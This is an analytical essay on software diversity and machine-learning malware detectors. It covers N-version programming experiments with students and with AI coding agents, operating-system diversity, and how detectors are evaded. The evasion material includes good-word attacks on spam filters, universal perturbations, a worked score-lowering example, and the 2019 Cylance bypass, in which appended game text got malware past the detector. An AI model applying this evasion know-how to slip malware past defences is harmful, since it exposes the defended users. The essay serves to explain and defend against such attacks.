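In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Some safety systems already relied on pairs of such programs. Swedish State Railways, for example, used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if their results differed.

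Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program reads simulated radar points, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

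The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them. The points are in line if that angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of these cases. All the shared mistakes in the first analysis involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher or classroom cannot explain them.

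The dispute lasted for years. The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They objected that the programmers were students with no prescribed way of working, that the task was small, and that 200 tests were too few. They also pointed to a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. They argued that a more disciplined process would have eliminated most of the faults that Knight and Leveson found.

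Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs were more reliable than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The students had also tested their own programs before the 200 tests. Counting identical faults does not show how often programs fail together, because two different mistakes can cause failures on the same input. Nobody had tested the UCLA programs for independence, and their 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

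The best evidence in this dispute came from a third experiment. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics collected 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The critics had a point about scale, since the student programs had at most about a thousand lines, but they had no measurements showing that a stricter process would produce independent failures. Knight and Leveson had written that N-version programming might still reach the required reliability, perhaps with more versions than the theory of independence suggests.

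### The repetition with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. A coding agent is a tool that uses a language model to write, run and correct programs. The researchers used five such tools with 23 models and asked each model to follow the original specification and write one program each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

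This time 27 programs never failed. Two or more of the others failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. In 121 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those pairs the programs came from different agent tools.

Most of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three given points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake will report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6, although they do. Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.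 This part seems to have been hard rather than ambiguous, because the question has a clear answer.

The researchers then formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and took a majority vote within each. On average, a single program failed on 387.44 of the million inputs, and a group of three failed on 130.99. The researchers call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

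### How voting can help without independence

These findings are compatible because voting can help even when the programs' failures are far from independent. A vote among three programs removes every failure that only one of them makes, even if they share other failures. The table gives average failures per million inputs, with the last column calculated from the failure rates of the individual programs.

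| Programs | Single program | Majority of three | Majority of three if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 by students | about 700 | about 40 | about 1 |
| 48 by coding agents | 387 | 131 | about 0.3 |

In both experiments, the vote failed less often than the average program. But the student groups still failed about 40 times as often as groups of independent programs would have, and the agent groups about 400 times as often. The agents' shared failures involved many programs at once. Counting only the inputs with a shared failure makes the agents look less correlated than the students (3.7 times the predicted number, compared with ten times), because it treats an input on which two programs fail the same as one on which many fail.

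The averages also make voting with coding agents look better than it was for most groups. One program failed on 10,469 inputs, while the other 47 averaged about 173 each. Most of the drop from 387 to 131 therefore came from outvoting a single bad program. Voting helps someone who doesn't know which program is bad, but it did little about the shared mistake. The worst group of three still failed on 419 inputs, because a correct program loses the vote when the other two make the same error.

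Many groups also did well simply because they had good members. The researchers report 11,844 groups with no failures, but 10,296 of these must have contained at least two of the 27 programs that never failed. None of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed. Someone who could identify such programs in advance would gain more by choosing one of them than by taking a vote among programs picked at random. Similarly, in Chen and colleagues' simulated network, the quality of the versions mattered more than their number.

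An average also doesn't guarantee that a particular group is reliable. Littlewood and colleagues point out that in the student experiment, some groups of three programs were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### Flaws that operating systems share

Both experiments used small programs and random inputs. *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) examined security flaws in complete operating systems, using reports from 1994 to 2011 in the US National Vulnerability Database. It covered 11 systems in four families: Windows, Linux, Solaris and BSD. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (Hernandez-Castro and Rossman, 2018) gives the total as 2,270 vulnerabilities. For most pairs of systems, few of the vulnerabilities affected both.

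Garcia and colleagues studied whether using different operating systems could protect a service that runs as several copies. The service keeps working as long as an attacker controls only a minority of the copies, usually less than a third. If the copies run different systems with no flaws in common, the attacker needs a different flaw for each one, and the defenders may patch the first before the attacker finds the last. The best combination of four systems was OpenBSD, Debian, Solaris and Windows 2003, one from each family.

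The researchers assumed that a single exploit works on every system with a shared flaw. This probably overstates the danger, because an attacker may have to write a separate exploit for each system. But the database contains only reported flaws, and a low count does not mean a low risk, because a capable attacker needs only one shared flaw that the defenders do not know about.

The count supports buying from different families, but it provides less evidence about systems that differ only in name. Hernandez-Castro and Rossman measured the variety of operating systems on desktop computers in June 2013 as an effective number, the number of equally common systems that would give the same variety. It was 3.97 when they counted every release of Windows, Mac OS and Linux as a separate system, and 1.39 when they grouped the releases by family. They thought the true figure was probably closer to 1.39,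 because releases in the same family share millions of lines of code.

### Forcing different methods

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, programs from separate teams can never, on average, fail together less often than independent programs would, because the variance cannot be negative. Littlewood and Miller's model uses a covariance instead, which can be negative. They therefore studied forced diversity, which means requiring the teams to use different methods instead of leaving the differences to chance.

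Suppose one of the two detectors inspects files without running them, the other watches what programs do, and a different tenth of files is hard for each. Each detector still misses 55% of its own hard files and 5% of everything else, including the other's hard files. Each again misses 10% overall, but only 0.75% of files get past both, less than the 1% expected if their misses were independent. An attacker's best choice is now a file from either hard tenth, but only 2.75% of those get past both detectors, compared with 30.25% when the detectors had the same hard files.

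Real methods rarely divide the difficult inputs so neatly. Littlewood and Miller found a positive covariance in data from the experiment with 27 programs and a negative one in data from an experiment where researchers had planted errors in programs. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived. But a positive covariance can still be smaller than the one between two programs made by the same method, so using different methods can make shared failures less common, even if they remain more common than they would be if the programs failed independently.

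Different inputs have to be difficult for different methods, and changing tools may not achieve that. Ron and colleagues varied the programming language, the agent and the model. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages that they could compare, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Switching from Pascal to Rust does not correct an author's misunderstanding of the problem, such as which circle to compute.

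Two good detectors of the same kind can outperform two of different kinds if the second kind is bad enough. In the example, the second kind would have to miss about a third of all harmful files before this happened, so a weaker product can be worth accepting for the sake of variety. But it is difficult to know where each method is weak, and according to Littlewood and colleagues, developers seldom do.

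Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether software diversity is worth the effort. Airbus forced diversity in the flight-control software of its A320. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help catch mistakes in the requirements. If the requirements are wrong, every team that follows them correctly will make the same mistake.

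## How evading a detector differs from exploiting a program

Learned detectors often fail even though their code works as the programmers intended. The code correctly extracts a harmful file's features and computes its score, but the score falls below the detection threshold. An attacker can cause this failure without exploiting a programming mistake, but doing so does not give the attacker control of the detector. Both facts affect what an attacker gains when many machines run the same product.

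### What counts as evasion

Getting a modified malicious file past a detector counts as evasion only if the file can still do harm. Malware with all its harmful code deleted would also get past the detector, but it would be useless to the attacker.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give a formal definition for real objects such as programs. Let z be the original program, T a series of changes, and T(z) the program that results. For a detector with a score s and a threshold t, the attacker looks for a T such that

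s(T(z)) < t

and four conditions hold:

- The attacker is able to make the changes. It is often possible to add material to a program, for example, but not to remove any without breaking it.
- T(z) keeps the harmful function. No general method can decide whether two programs do the same thing, so the researchers require T(z) to behave like z in a chosen set of tests.
- T(z) looks plausible to a person who inspects it.
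- The changes survive any processing that comes before the model, such as a tool that strips out unused code.

The detector's four trees gave the invented file invoice_viewer.exe a sum of 2.2, which corresponds to a score of 0.90. The threshold of 0.871 corresponds to a sum of about 1.91, so the attacker has to lower the sum by about 0.3. If material added to the file changes the result of one yes-or-no test, so that the tree that returned +0.6 now returns +0.2, the sum falls to 1.8 and the score to 0.86. The product then lets the file run, and the malware does what it did before.

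Calculating which features would lower a detector's score is much easier than building a working program that has them. The detector turns a file into a list of numbers, but there is no general way to turn such a list back into a file. Changing one feature also tends to alter others. Added text may make a file look less random, but it also makes the file longer. Pierazzi and colleagues counted only about 40 studies of malware among more than 1,600 papers on attacks against machine learning, and many of the 40 changed only the numbers. Their own method produced thousands of working Android apps, in a few minutes each on average. These apps evaded both a well-known classifier and a version of it that other researchers had hardened against evasion.

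### How it differs from an exploit

Most exploits depend on a mistake in a program's code or settings, but evasion does not require one. In a note of March 2020, CERT/CC described misclassification as a vulnerability in an algorithm, not in any one product. The note covers neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors on the training examples. According to CERT/CC, an attacker who can interact with such a network can always fool it, using anywhere from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time. This is a strong claim, and it does not cover decision trees like those in the example. But misclassification fits CERT/CC's broad definition of a vulnerability, which does not require a programming mistake.

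Evasion is also harder to notice. A failed exploit often crashes the program it attacks. A successful one may be silent, as on the 22 firewalls where the PHP attacker left only a backdoor, but it still changes something on the machine that an investigator can look for. A detector that misses a malicious file labels it "harmless", as it does nearly every other file. The defender learns of the miss only if another defence catches the file or the damage becomes apparent.

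NIST's examples of evasion outside the laboratory include attacks on a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. The detector sent pages it classified with low confidence to human analysts. Researchers found 100 deliberate evasions among 4,600 of these cases, mostly using simple methods such as cropping or blurring an image. The sample excluded pages that the detector had labelled harmless with high confidence, so the count leaves out the most successful evasions.

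A patch can remove a coding error completely. A detector's maker can block a particular evasive file, or retrain the model on it, but other evasive files will remain because the scores of harmful and harmless files overlap. Published defences have a poor record. NIST cites one evaluation that bypassed 10 methods of detecting manipulated inputs and another that defeated 13 defences. Adversarial training, which adds manipulated examples with their correct labels to the training data, has held up better, but it usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. CERT/CC recommends it but acknowledges that it guarantees nothing. CERT/CC's earlier note on a bypass of Cylance's AI-based antivirus, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), warned that an easy solution was unlikely.

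The last difference is that an exploit can run the attacker's code with all the powers of the program it takes over, while evasion only gets a file past one check. Someone or something still has to run the file, the operating system still restricts what it can do, and other defences may stop it. In the 2003 monoculture argument, failure spreads because each captured machine attacks others. An evaded detector does not attack anything, so any spread has to come from the malware it let through, and even a worm that evades the antivirus software on every machine still needs a way into each one.

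### One file or most files

Some evasions work for only one file. If all the targets run the same detector, the attacker can send that file to all of them. But once someone reports a copy, the detector's maker can send the file's fingerprint to every customer as a signature, and the file no longer evades the detector on any of their machines.

A universal bypass is one change that makes a detector miss most of the harmful inputs it is applied to. When the maker blocks one file, the attacker can make the same change to another, or sell the method to people with different malware. A list of fingerprints will not keep up, so the maker has to make the detector resist the change itself. "Universal" refers only to the files, so a universal bypass of one product may be useless against every other product.

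The idea became well known through work on images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2016) describes a single faint pattern that changed a classifier's label for more than nine out of ten photographs it was added to. For other networks, the rate was nearly 80%. The paper also describes several very different patterns that worked against the same network, which suggests that blocking one pattern may leave others available.

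Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tried the same thing with malware. Their simulated attacker knew a tenth of the target's training files, trained a substitute model on them, computed one change and applied it to all the malware. The target, a small neural network, then labelled between 71% and 100% of the malware harmless, depending on the dataset and the size of the change. For Windows files, the attacker could alter only 17 of 2,381 features, and only by increasing them. Using the same change for every file worked about as well as tailoring one to each file. These were changes to lists of features, and real programs may be harder to change.

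Yang and colleagues also added a second detector, which looks for files unlike the training data and sends the strangest ones to a human analyst. Against one version of this detector, a larger change sometimes worked less well than a smaller one because it made files look unusual, even though it pushed them further towards the harmless side of the classifier.

Universal changes were less effective in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023), where reusing exactly the same changes failed against most of the hardened detectors. But the researchers looked for changes that happened to recur among evasive files they had already made. An attacker who searched for a widely useful change from the start would probably do better.

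### Good words in spam

Spam filters are an early measured case of harmless content outweighing harmful content. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) examines filters that give each word a weight, positive if the word is typical of spam and negative if typical of legitimate email. A filter adds up the weights in a message and blocks it if the sum exceeds a threshold. A spammer can therefore leave the advertisement unchanged and add "good" words until the sum is low enough. If a message is 1 point above the threshold and each added word has a weight of −0.05, about 20 words are enough.

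Lowd and Meek trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. A naive Bayes filter works out each word's weight separately, from how often the word occurs in spam and in legitimate email. A maximum entropy filter adjusts all the weights together. The researchers set both thresholds so that the filters wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate messages, a high rate that they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were easier to evade.

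The table gives the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best list made without testing the filter | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

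The lists in the first row consist of words that are common in ordinary English and rare in spam. Words that were merely common were much less effective, and an attack needed about 850 to 2,100 of them. Random dictionary words made a message more likely to be classified as spam, because spammers had been adding them for some time and the filters had learned to associate them with spam.

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter on ordinary email, yet nine well-chosen words were enough to defeat it. It had given some words very large negative weights, which made it more accurate on ordinary email but also let a spammer lower a message's spam score further with each of those words. A buyer who compared the two filters on ordinary email would have chosen the one that was easier to evade by testing words against it.

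Lowd and Meek then let the simulated spammer add up to 100 words to each message. This cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining on the altered messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. But Lowd and Meek tested the retrained filters against the same word lists, not against a spammer who had searched for new words. They "assume (and hope!)" that retraining can be faster than that search.

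A good list of words is a universal bypass because it works for a large share of spam. *Adversarial Learning* (2005) poses the general problem of how an attacker can learn enough about an unknown classifier to evade it. It gives efficient methods for linear classifiers, which add up weights as these filters do. Modern malware detectors are usually more complicated, but they too combine evidence for and against a file into one score.

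### Attacks on the product and faulty updates

An evaded detector still runs normally. Security products have also failed on many machines without being evaded, in some cases because an attacker took them over and in others because their own maker broke them.

The Witty worm, which began to spread on March 19, 2004, attacked firewall products made by Internet Security Systems. It exploited a coding error in the part that inspected chat traffic. A firewall has to read traffic from strangers to do its job, so the worm could infect a machine without any action by its user. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) estimates that it infected at most 12,000 machines, nearly all the vulnerable ones, in about 45 minutes. The worm then overwrote random parts of their disks. Half of the infected machines were inactive within 12 hours, and Shannon and Moore believe this was mainly because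 the worm had crashed them.

The true number of victims may have been higher. Mikko (2004), in *Witty once more*, a post on antivirus company F-Secure's blog, notes that the worm wrecked some machines before anyone could count them and that other firewalls hid some infections. Accounts also differ on how the worm infected 110 machines in its first ten seconds. Shannon and Moore concluded that the attacker had a list of targets or already controlled some machines. Errata Security's *The (wrong) theory* (2014) instead attributes the fast start to US military computers that monitored traffic to a large range of Internet addresses, so that one of the worm's first random messages was likely to reach one of them.

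The Witty worm differs from an evasion on all four points. It needed a coding error, its damage was obvious, a patch removed the flaw, and it ran the attacker's code. The patch had come out only the day before the worm, so even careful users had little time to install it. Witty also attacked a much smaller population than Slammer had, which shows that a product's users can fail together even when the product does not dominate the market.

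The CrowdStrike failure of July 19, 2024, involved no attacker. CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, regularly receives files of new rules for spotting suspicious behaviour. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one type of rule was defined with 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier rules of this type had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the mismatch did no harm. A new rule required a particular value, so the program tried to read the missing input. Because the program was running in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer.

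Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of affected Windows devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows devices. Many belonged to companies that run critical services, so the effects were much greater than that percentage suggests. Fortune (2024) reported that Delta Air Lines estimated its losses from cancelled flights at more than $500 million. By July 29, about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

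CrowdStrike could fix the error completely by supplying the missing input and making the program check the number of inputs before reading them. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) adds that the company's own analysis and an outside review both found that no attacker could have exploited the bug. The faulty rules were separate from Falcon's AI models, so Falcon would have crashed even if those models had been impossible to evade.

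The update hit about 700 times as many machines as Witty is thought to have infected, because the maker's own delivery system distributed it. An attacker with a universal bypass has no such system. The bypass may work on millions of machines, but it does no harm to a machine until a harmful file reaches it.

Safeguards against faulty updates can make evasion last longer. After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing new rules in stages, first to a small group of machines and then to larger ones, pausing to check for problems. It also gave customers more control over when they receive updates. Staged release would have spared most of the 8.5 million machines, but when a new rule is meant to stop an evasion, the machines in later groups stay exposed for longer.

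### When a bypass is worth finding

An attacker has to weigh the effort of finding a bypass against the number of targets it opens. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million emails past a filter. If the filter protected only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 test messages might be too many.

The same reasoning applies to antivirus products. Suppose a bypass costs $100,000 to find and earns an average of $49 per target after delivery costs, including the many targets on which the attack fails. Suppose also that there are 10,000 targets, which either all run the same detector or are divided equally among ten designs that each need their own bypass.

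| Cost of finding each bypass | Result with 10,000 identical targets | Result for each of ten designs with 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $390,000 gain | $51,000 loss |
| $5,000 | $485,000 gain | $44,000 gain |

If each attack costs $100,000 to develop, the identical targets are well worth attacking, but none of the ten different designs is. If each attack costs $5,000, all ten designs are worth attacking, and the attacker's total profit is $440,000, only about 9% less than if the targets were identical.

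In general, an attack on one design pays if

number of targets × gain per target > cost of the bypass.

A thousand targets bring this attacker $49,000, and ten thousand bring $490,000. Variety therefore stops the attacker only if a bypass costs between those amounts, because a less expensive bypass is profitable against every design, and a more expensive one isn't worth it even when all the targets are identical.

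The example leaves out how long the bypass keeps working. An attacker who spends $100,000 on a bypass needs 2,041 targets to make a profit. If the maker notices the bypass and blocks it after 2,000 targets, the attacker loses $2,000, even though all the targets are identical. Quick repair can protect a monoculture as effectively as variety does, provided somebody notices the detector's misses.

The calculation also assumes that every bypass costs the same, but an attacker who has studied one detector may need less work to bypass the next. If the first bypass cost $100,000 and each later one $30,000, attacking all ten designs would bring in $120,000 overall. The calculation applies only to attackers who want money. A government that wants to read one ministry's files may be willing to pay $100,000 for a single target.

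The most important assumption is that a bypass of one design does not work on the others. If a $100,000 bypass also worked on about 12% of the targets with the other nine designs, the attacker would break even. The evidence on whether bypasses stay below that level is mixed. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (Salman, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that programs altered to evade one detector were generally less effective against others. But *URET* (2023) tested 38 malicious programs altered to evade a model on VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products, and found that the average detection rate fell from 82% before the changes to 58% after them, a loss of nearly three in ten detections. Some of that drop probably came from signatures that no longer matched the altered files. Those misses would have occurred whichever model the researchers had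 set out to evade, but they are worth as much to an attacker as any others.

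## The 2019 bypass of Cylance's AI-based antivirus

In July 2019, two security researchers in Sydney reported a bypass of CylancePROTECT, a leading antivirus product that relied more heavily on machine learning than most of its rivals. They said the work had taken about a week, a detail that attackers seldom publish. The researchers, the company and CERT/CC all published accounts of the case, but they disagreed about how serious the bypass was and what had caused it.

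### What Cylance claimed

Cylance's selling point was that its model did not need the constant updates that signature-based products require. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), the company retrained its models only about every six months, and customers had to update only if they wanted the latest improvements.

The main public evidence for this claim came from a test that Cylance sponsored. In *Predictive Malware Response Test* (2018), the British laboratory SE Labs took a Cylance model built in May 2015, disconnected it from the Internet, and exposed it to 45 malicious files that had first appeared 11 to 33 months later. The files came from nine well-known families, including WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017. The model stopped 43 of the 45 files and raised no false alarms on 50 popular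 applications and 50 popular websites. In BlackBerry's *Cylance vs. Future Threats* (2018), a post from before BlackBerry bought the company, Cylance's staff wrote that customers could go over two years without updates and still be protected from all the families in the test.

Cylance supplied the model, but SE Labs chose the malware and did not show it to Cylance beforehand, so the result is reasonable evidence that the model could recognise later malware. But the sample was small, at 45 files. The people who wrote them had probably not studied this model to evade it, so the test could not show how the model would cope with deliberate attempts to fool it.

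Both qualities that the test demonstrated also help an attacker. The model worked without an Internet connection, so a copy of the product contained everything needed to score a file. It also stayed in use for a long time, which gives an attacker more time to exploit a bypass.

### A week of analysis

Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, who ran the small security company Skylight Cyber, write in *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) that they chose Cylance because its product was publicly available and many people regarded the company as a leading vendor. In SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Ashkenazy adds that they wanted to test the idea of a defence that relied almost entirely on AI, which ruled out Symantec and Trend Micro. They had also tried to get CrowdStrike's product, but it was harder to obtain. Their choice is therefore not evidence that Cylance's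 detector was easier to fool than CrowdStrike's.

Ashkenazy and Zini analyzed the product, bypassed it and wrote the post in one week. They described themselves as "not AI experts", but had long experience of taking programs apart and getting past antivirus products. They worked on their own copy of the product.

Skylight's researchers published their findings on July 18, 2019, without telling Cylance first. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that they did not consider the bypass a software vulnerability. They withheld the details others would have needed to copy it and soon gave Cylance the technical information it needed for a fix. Loeb (2019) still called the publication completely irresponsible in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*.

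People who find flaws in software usually tell the maker first, so that a patch is ready when the public hears of the flaw. But researchers who attack machine learning usually publish without warning, as Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) point out in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*. One difficulty they mention is that no list shows which products use which algorithms, so a researcher who finds a flaw in an algorithm may not know whom to tell. That does not excuse Ashkenazy and Zini, who had studied one product from one company and found a vulnerability in it, by CERT/CC's broad definition.

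### How harmless text outweighed the signs of malware

Skylight Cyber found that the product turned each Windows program into about 7,000 numbers and passed them to a neural network, which returned a score from −1,000 for the most malicious files to +1,000 for the most harmless. Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, told Vice that the engine looked at 4 million features. Both counts may be right, because the researchers thought Cylance had started with a much larger set of features and kept the most useful ones.

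Many of the 7,000 numbers depended on text inside the file. Programs contain a lot of readable text, such as messages and function names, and this text tends to differ between harmless programs and malware, so a model can reasonably learn from it. But adding text to a program is much easier than changing most of its other features.

The product also had a list of a few dozen exceptions for particular families of programs. If a file closely resembled one of these families, the list overrode the network's score. One exception was for a popular online game. Ashkenazy and Zini guessed that Cylance had added it to stop false alarms on the game and had later retrained the network to accept the game. If so, the network might have learned to treat the game's text as strong evidence that a file was harmless.

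Their tests fit this guess. The product gave the researchers' slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a hacking tool that steals passwords, a score of −852. With text from the game added, the same program scored +999. Adding the text to WannaCry raised its score from −1,000 to +545. The researchers left the malicious code in these files unchanged, and it still worked.

Permeh told Vice that a model learns the attributes of good files during training, and that Cylance might have "overestimated the goodness" of some of them.

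Without the added text, Cylance detected the researchers' copy of Mimikatz, which they had altered by a single byte. They wrote that this put Cylance ahead of more than half of competing products. The model was therefore good at recognising altered malware, even though adding harmless text could make it miss the same program.

### What the success rates measure

Four success rates circulated in the press and in official notices, and they do not all measure the same thing.

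| Who gave the figure | Files tested | Share that got past the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Skylight Cyber | Ten leading malware samples of May 2019 | 100% |
| Skylight Cyber | 384 malicious files from online collections | 88.54% (340 files) |
| CERT/CC, repeating a reported figure | The researchers' malicious files | About 85% |
| Cylance, as quoted by CERT/CC | Internal tests, files not specified | 50% |

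The second and third figures probably come from the same 384 files. Vice puts the result at about 84%, and SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* puts it at over 83%. The researchers reached 88.54% with a stronger version of the same change. CERT/CC did not run its own test, so its 85% figure does not confirm the researchers' results.

The detector must have rated nearly all of these files as malicious at first. Their average score was −0.92 on a scale from −1 to 1, so at most 8% can have scored above zero. The first version of the change raised the average to 0.63, and the stronger one to 0.75.

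The ten leading samples are too few to show that the bypass always worked. If the true success rate were 85%, all ten files would get through about one time in five (0.85^10 = 0.197), so the two tests are consistent. If the true rate were 50%, all ten would get through only about one time in a thousand, so Cylance was probably measuring something else. CERT/CC describes the 50% as a success rate for creating bypasses, and Cylance may have used different files or different text.

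An attacker who can first test files on a private copy of the antivirus gains little from a bypass rate of 85% rather than 50%. At 50%, an attacker with five malicious programs has a 97% chance that at least one will evade detection, if the results are independent. CERT/CC concluded that finding a successful bypass would take little effort at either rate, and that even unsophisticated attackers could do it.

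### The quarrel over "universal"

Cylance confirmed a problem on the day of publication. Three days later, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) denied that the technique was a universal bypass and said it got past one of the product's anti-malware components "in certain circumstances".

The two sides used "universal" differently. The researchers meant that one simple change worked on almost any malicious program, whereas getting past an antivirus product had previously taken them separate work for each program. The change was a universal bypass in the usual sense by their figures, since the detector missed most of the malicious files they applied it to, but it fell just short by Cylance's figure of 50%. The company's reply was mostly about the rest of the product, which might stop a file that the model had let through.

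The evidence on that point mostly favours the researchers. They ran altered malware on virtual machines protected by CylancePROTECT, and nothing stopped it. Permeh told Vice that the product also used signatures and hand-written rules, but that the AI took precedence. Integrity360, a security company that worked with Cylance, advised customers in its notice *BlackBerry Cylance Resolution on Bypass Disclosure* to turn on additional memory and script protections and set both to block attacks. Some customers had presumably not done so. If the researchers had not either, Cylance was right that its full product offered more protection than their test showed, but those customers were no better protected than the test machines.

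### The patch

To fix the bypass, Cylance added checks for tampering to the part of the product that reads files, strengthened the model to detect when some features counted for too much, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. By July 21 the company had fixed the scoring on its own servers, and it promised to send new software to customers' machines within days. On July 31 it told CERT/CC that the repair was complete and that customers had received the patch automatically.

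Permeh had expected retraining to be quick. Ashkenazy doubted it, because the model's bias toward games had a purpose, and simply removing it might bring back false alarms on games. He thought Cylance could soon block the particular text he had used, but that attackers would easily get around such a fix, and that a real one would need different features, retraining and careful testing. Cylance removed features, so its repair went beyond the quick fix he had predicted. Its announcement did not include false-alarm rates for the repaired model, so it is hard to judge how the repair affected them.

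CERT/CC published its note on August 1. The next day, *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, directed users to it. CERT/CC was more cautious than the company. It expected the patch to stop the researchers' text from working and make similar bypasses harder to find, but thought an attacker could "almost certainly" still use the remaining features to bypass detection. It recommended that customers install the patch and keep other defences, such as filters on email and web traffic.

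The note had no CVE identifier, the standard catalogue number for a software flaw. Spring and colleagues, two of whom wrote the note, explain that many organisations use these numbers to decide what to patch, and that automatic scanners look them up. An organisation that relied on such a scanner would not have learned that its copy of Cylance's product was unpatched. This mattered less because customers did not need to install the patch themselves.

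### A general weakness or a faulty exception list

Outside experts disagreed about what caused the failure. If it was the exception list, other companies could avoid the problem by not building one, but if it was the way detectors learn, other products probably have similar weaknesses. Martijn Grooten, the editor of Virus Bulletin, which tests antivirus products, told Vice that the bypass was simply "how AI works". An anonymous machine-learning specialist blamed Cylance for promoting the system as AI when it had such a bias. Mello's *When machine learning is hacked* quotes the analyst Fernando Montenegro, who thought the problem was relying on a single model.

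There is good reason to think the list contributed to the bypass. The researchers used it to choose which game to try, and it may explain why the network favoured that game. Ashkenazy found such a list odd in an AI product, and CERT/CC called the design choices behind it uncommon.

The malware got through because the neural network gave the altered files high scores, not because they matched an entry on the list. To match one, a file had to resemble a known program in thousands of respects, and the researchers soon gave up on imitating one. The network calculated its score before the product consulted the list, so deleting the list would not have changed those scores. In an update of September 7, 2019, Skylight Cyber also reported that text from many other games worked just as well, although some of those games may have been on the list too.

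Lowd and Meek's spam filters had no exception list, but harmless words still defeated them. Like Cylance's model, they weighed harmless evidence against harmful evidence, and an attacker could add harmless evidence without removing the harmful evidence. Cylance's exception list therefore doesn't explain why added text could help at all, though it probably explains why text from one game had such a large effect on so many files.

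CERT/CC called the model's over-reliance on specific details an instance of a common weakness in machine learning, so it expected no easy solution. Cylance's model was a neural network, and CERT/CC argued largely by analogy with other neural networks that researchers had already fooled, such as those that recognise faces or guide self-driving cars. It acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes such deception harder. Deception might be harder with files because an altered program, unlike an altered photograph, has to keep working.

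*Evading Machine Learning Malware Detection*, a white paper by Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues for a 2017 security conference, had already reviewed attacks of this kind on malware detectors that use machine learning. Pierazzi and colleagues reported their evasive Android apps a few months after the note. The structure of programs makes evasion harder but evidently does not prevent it.

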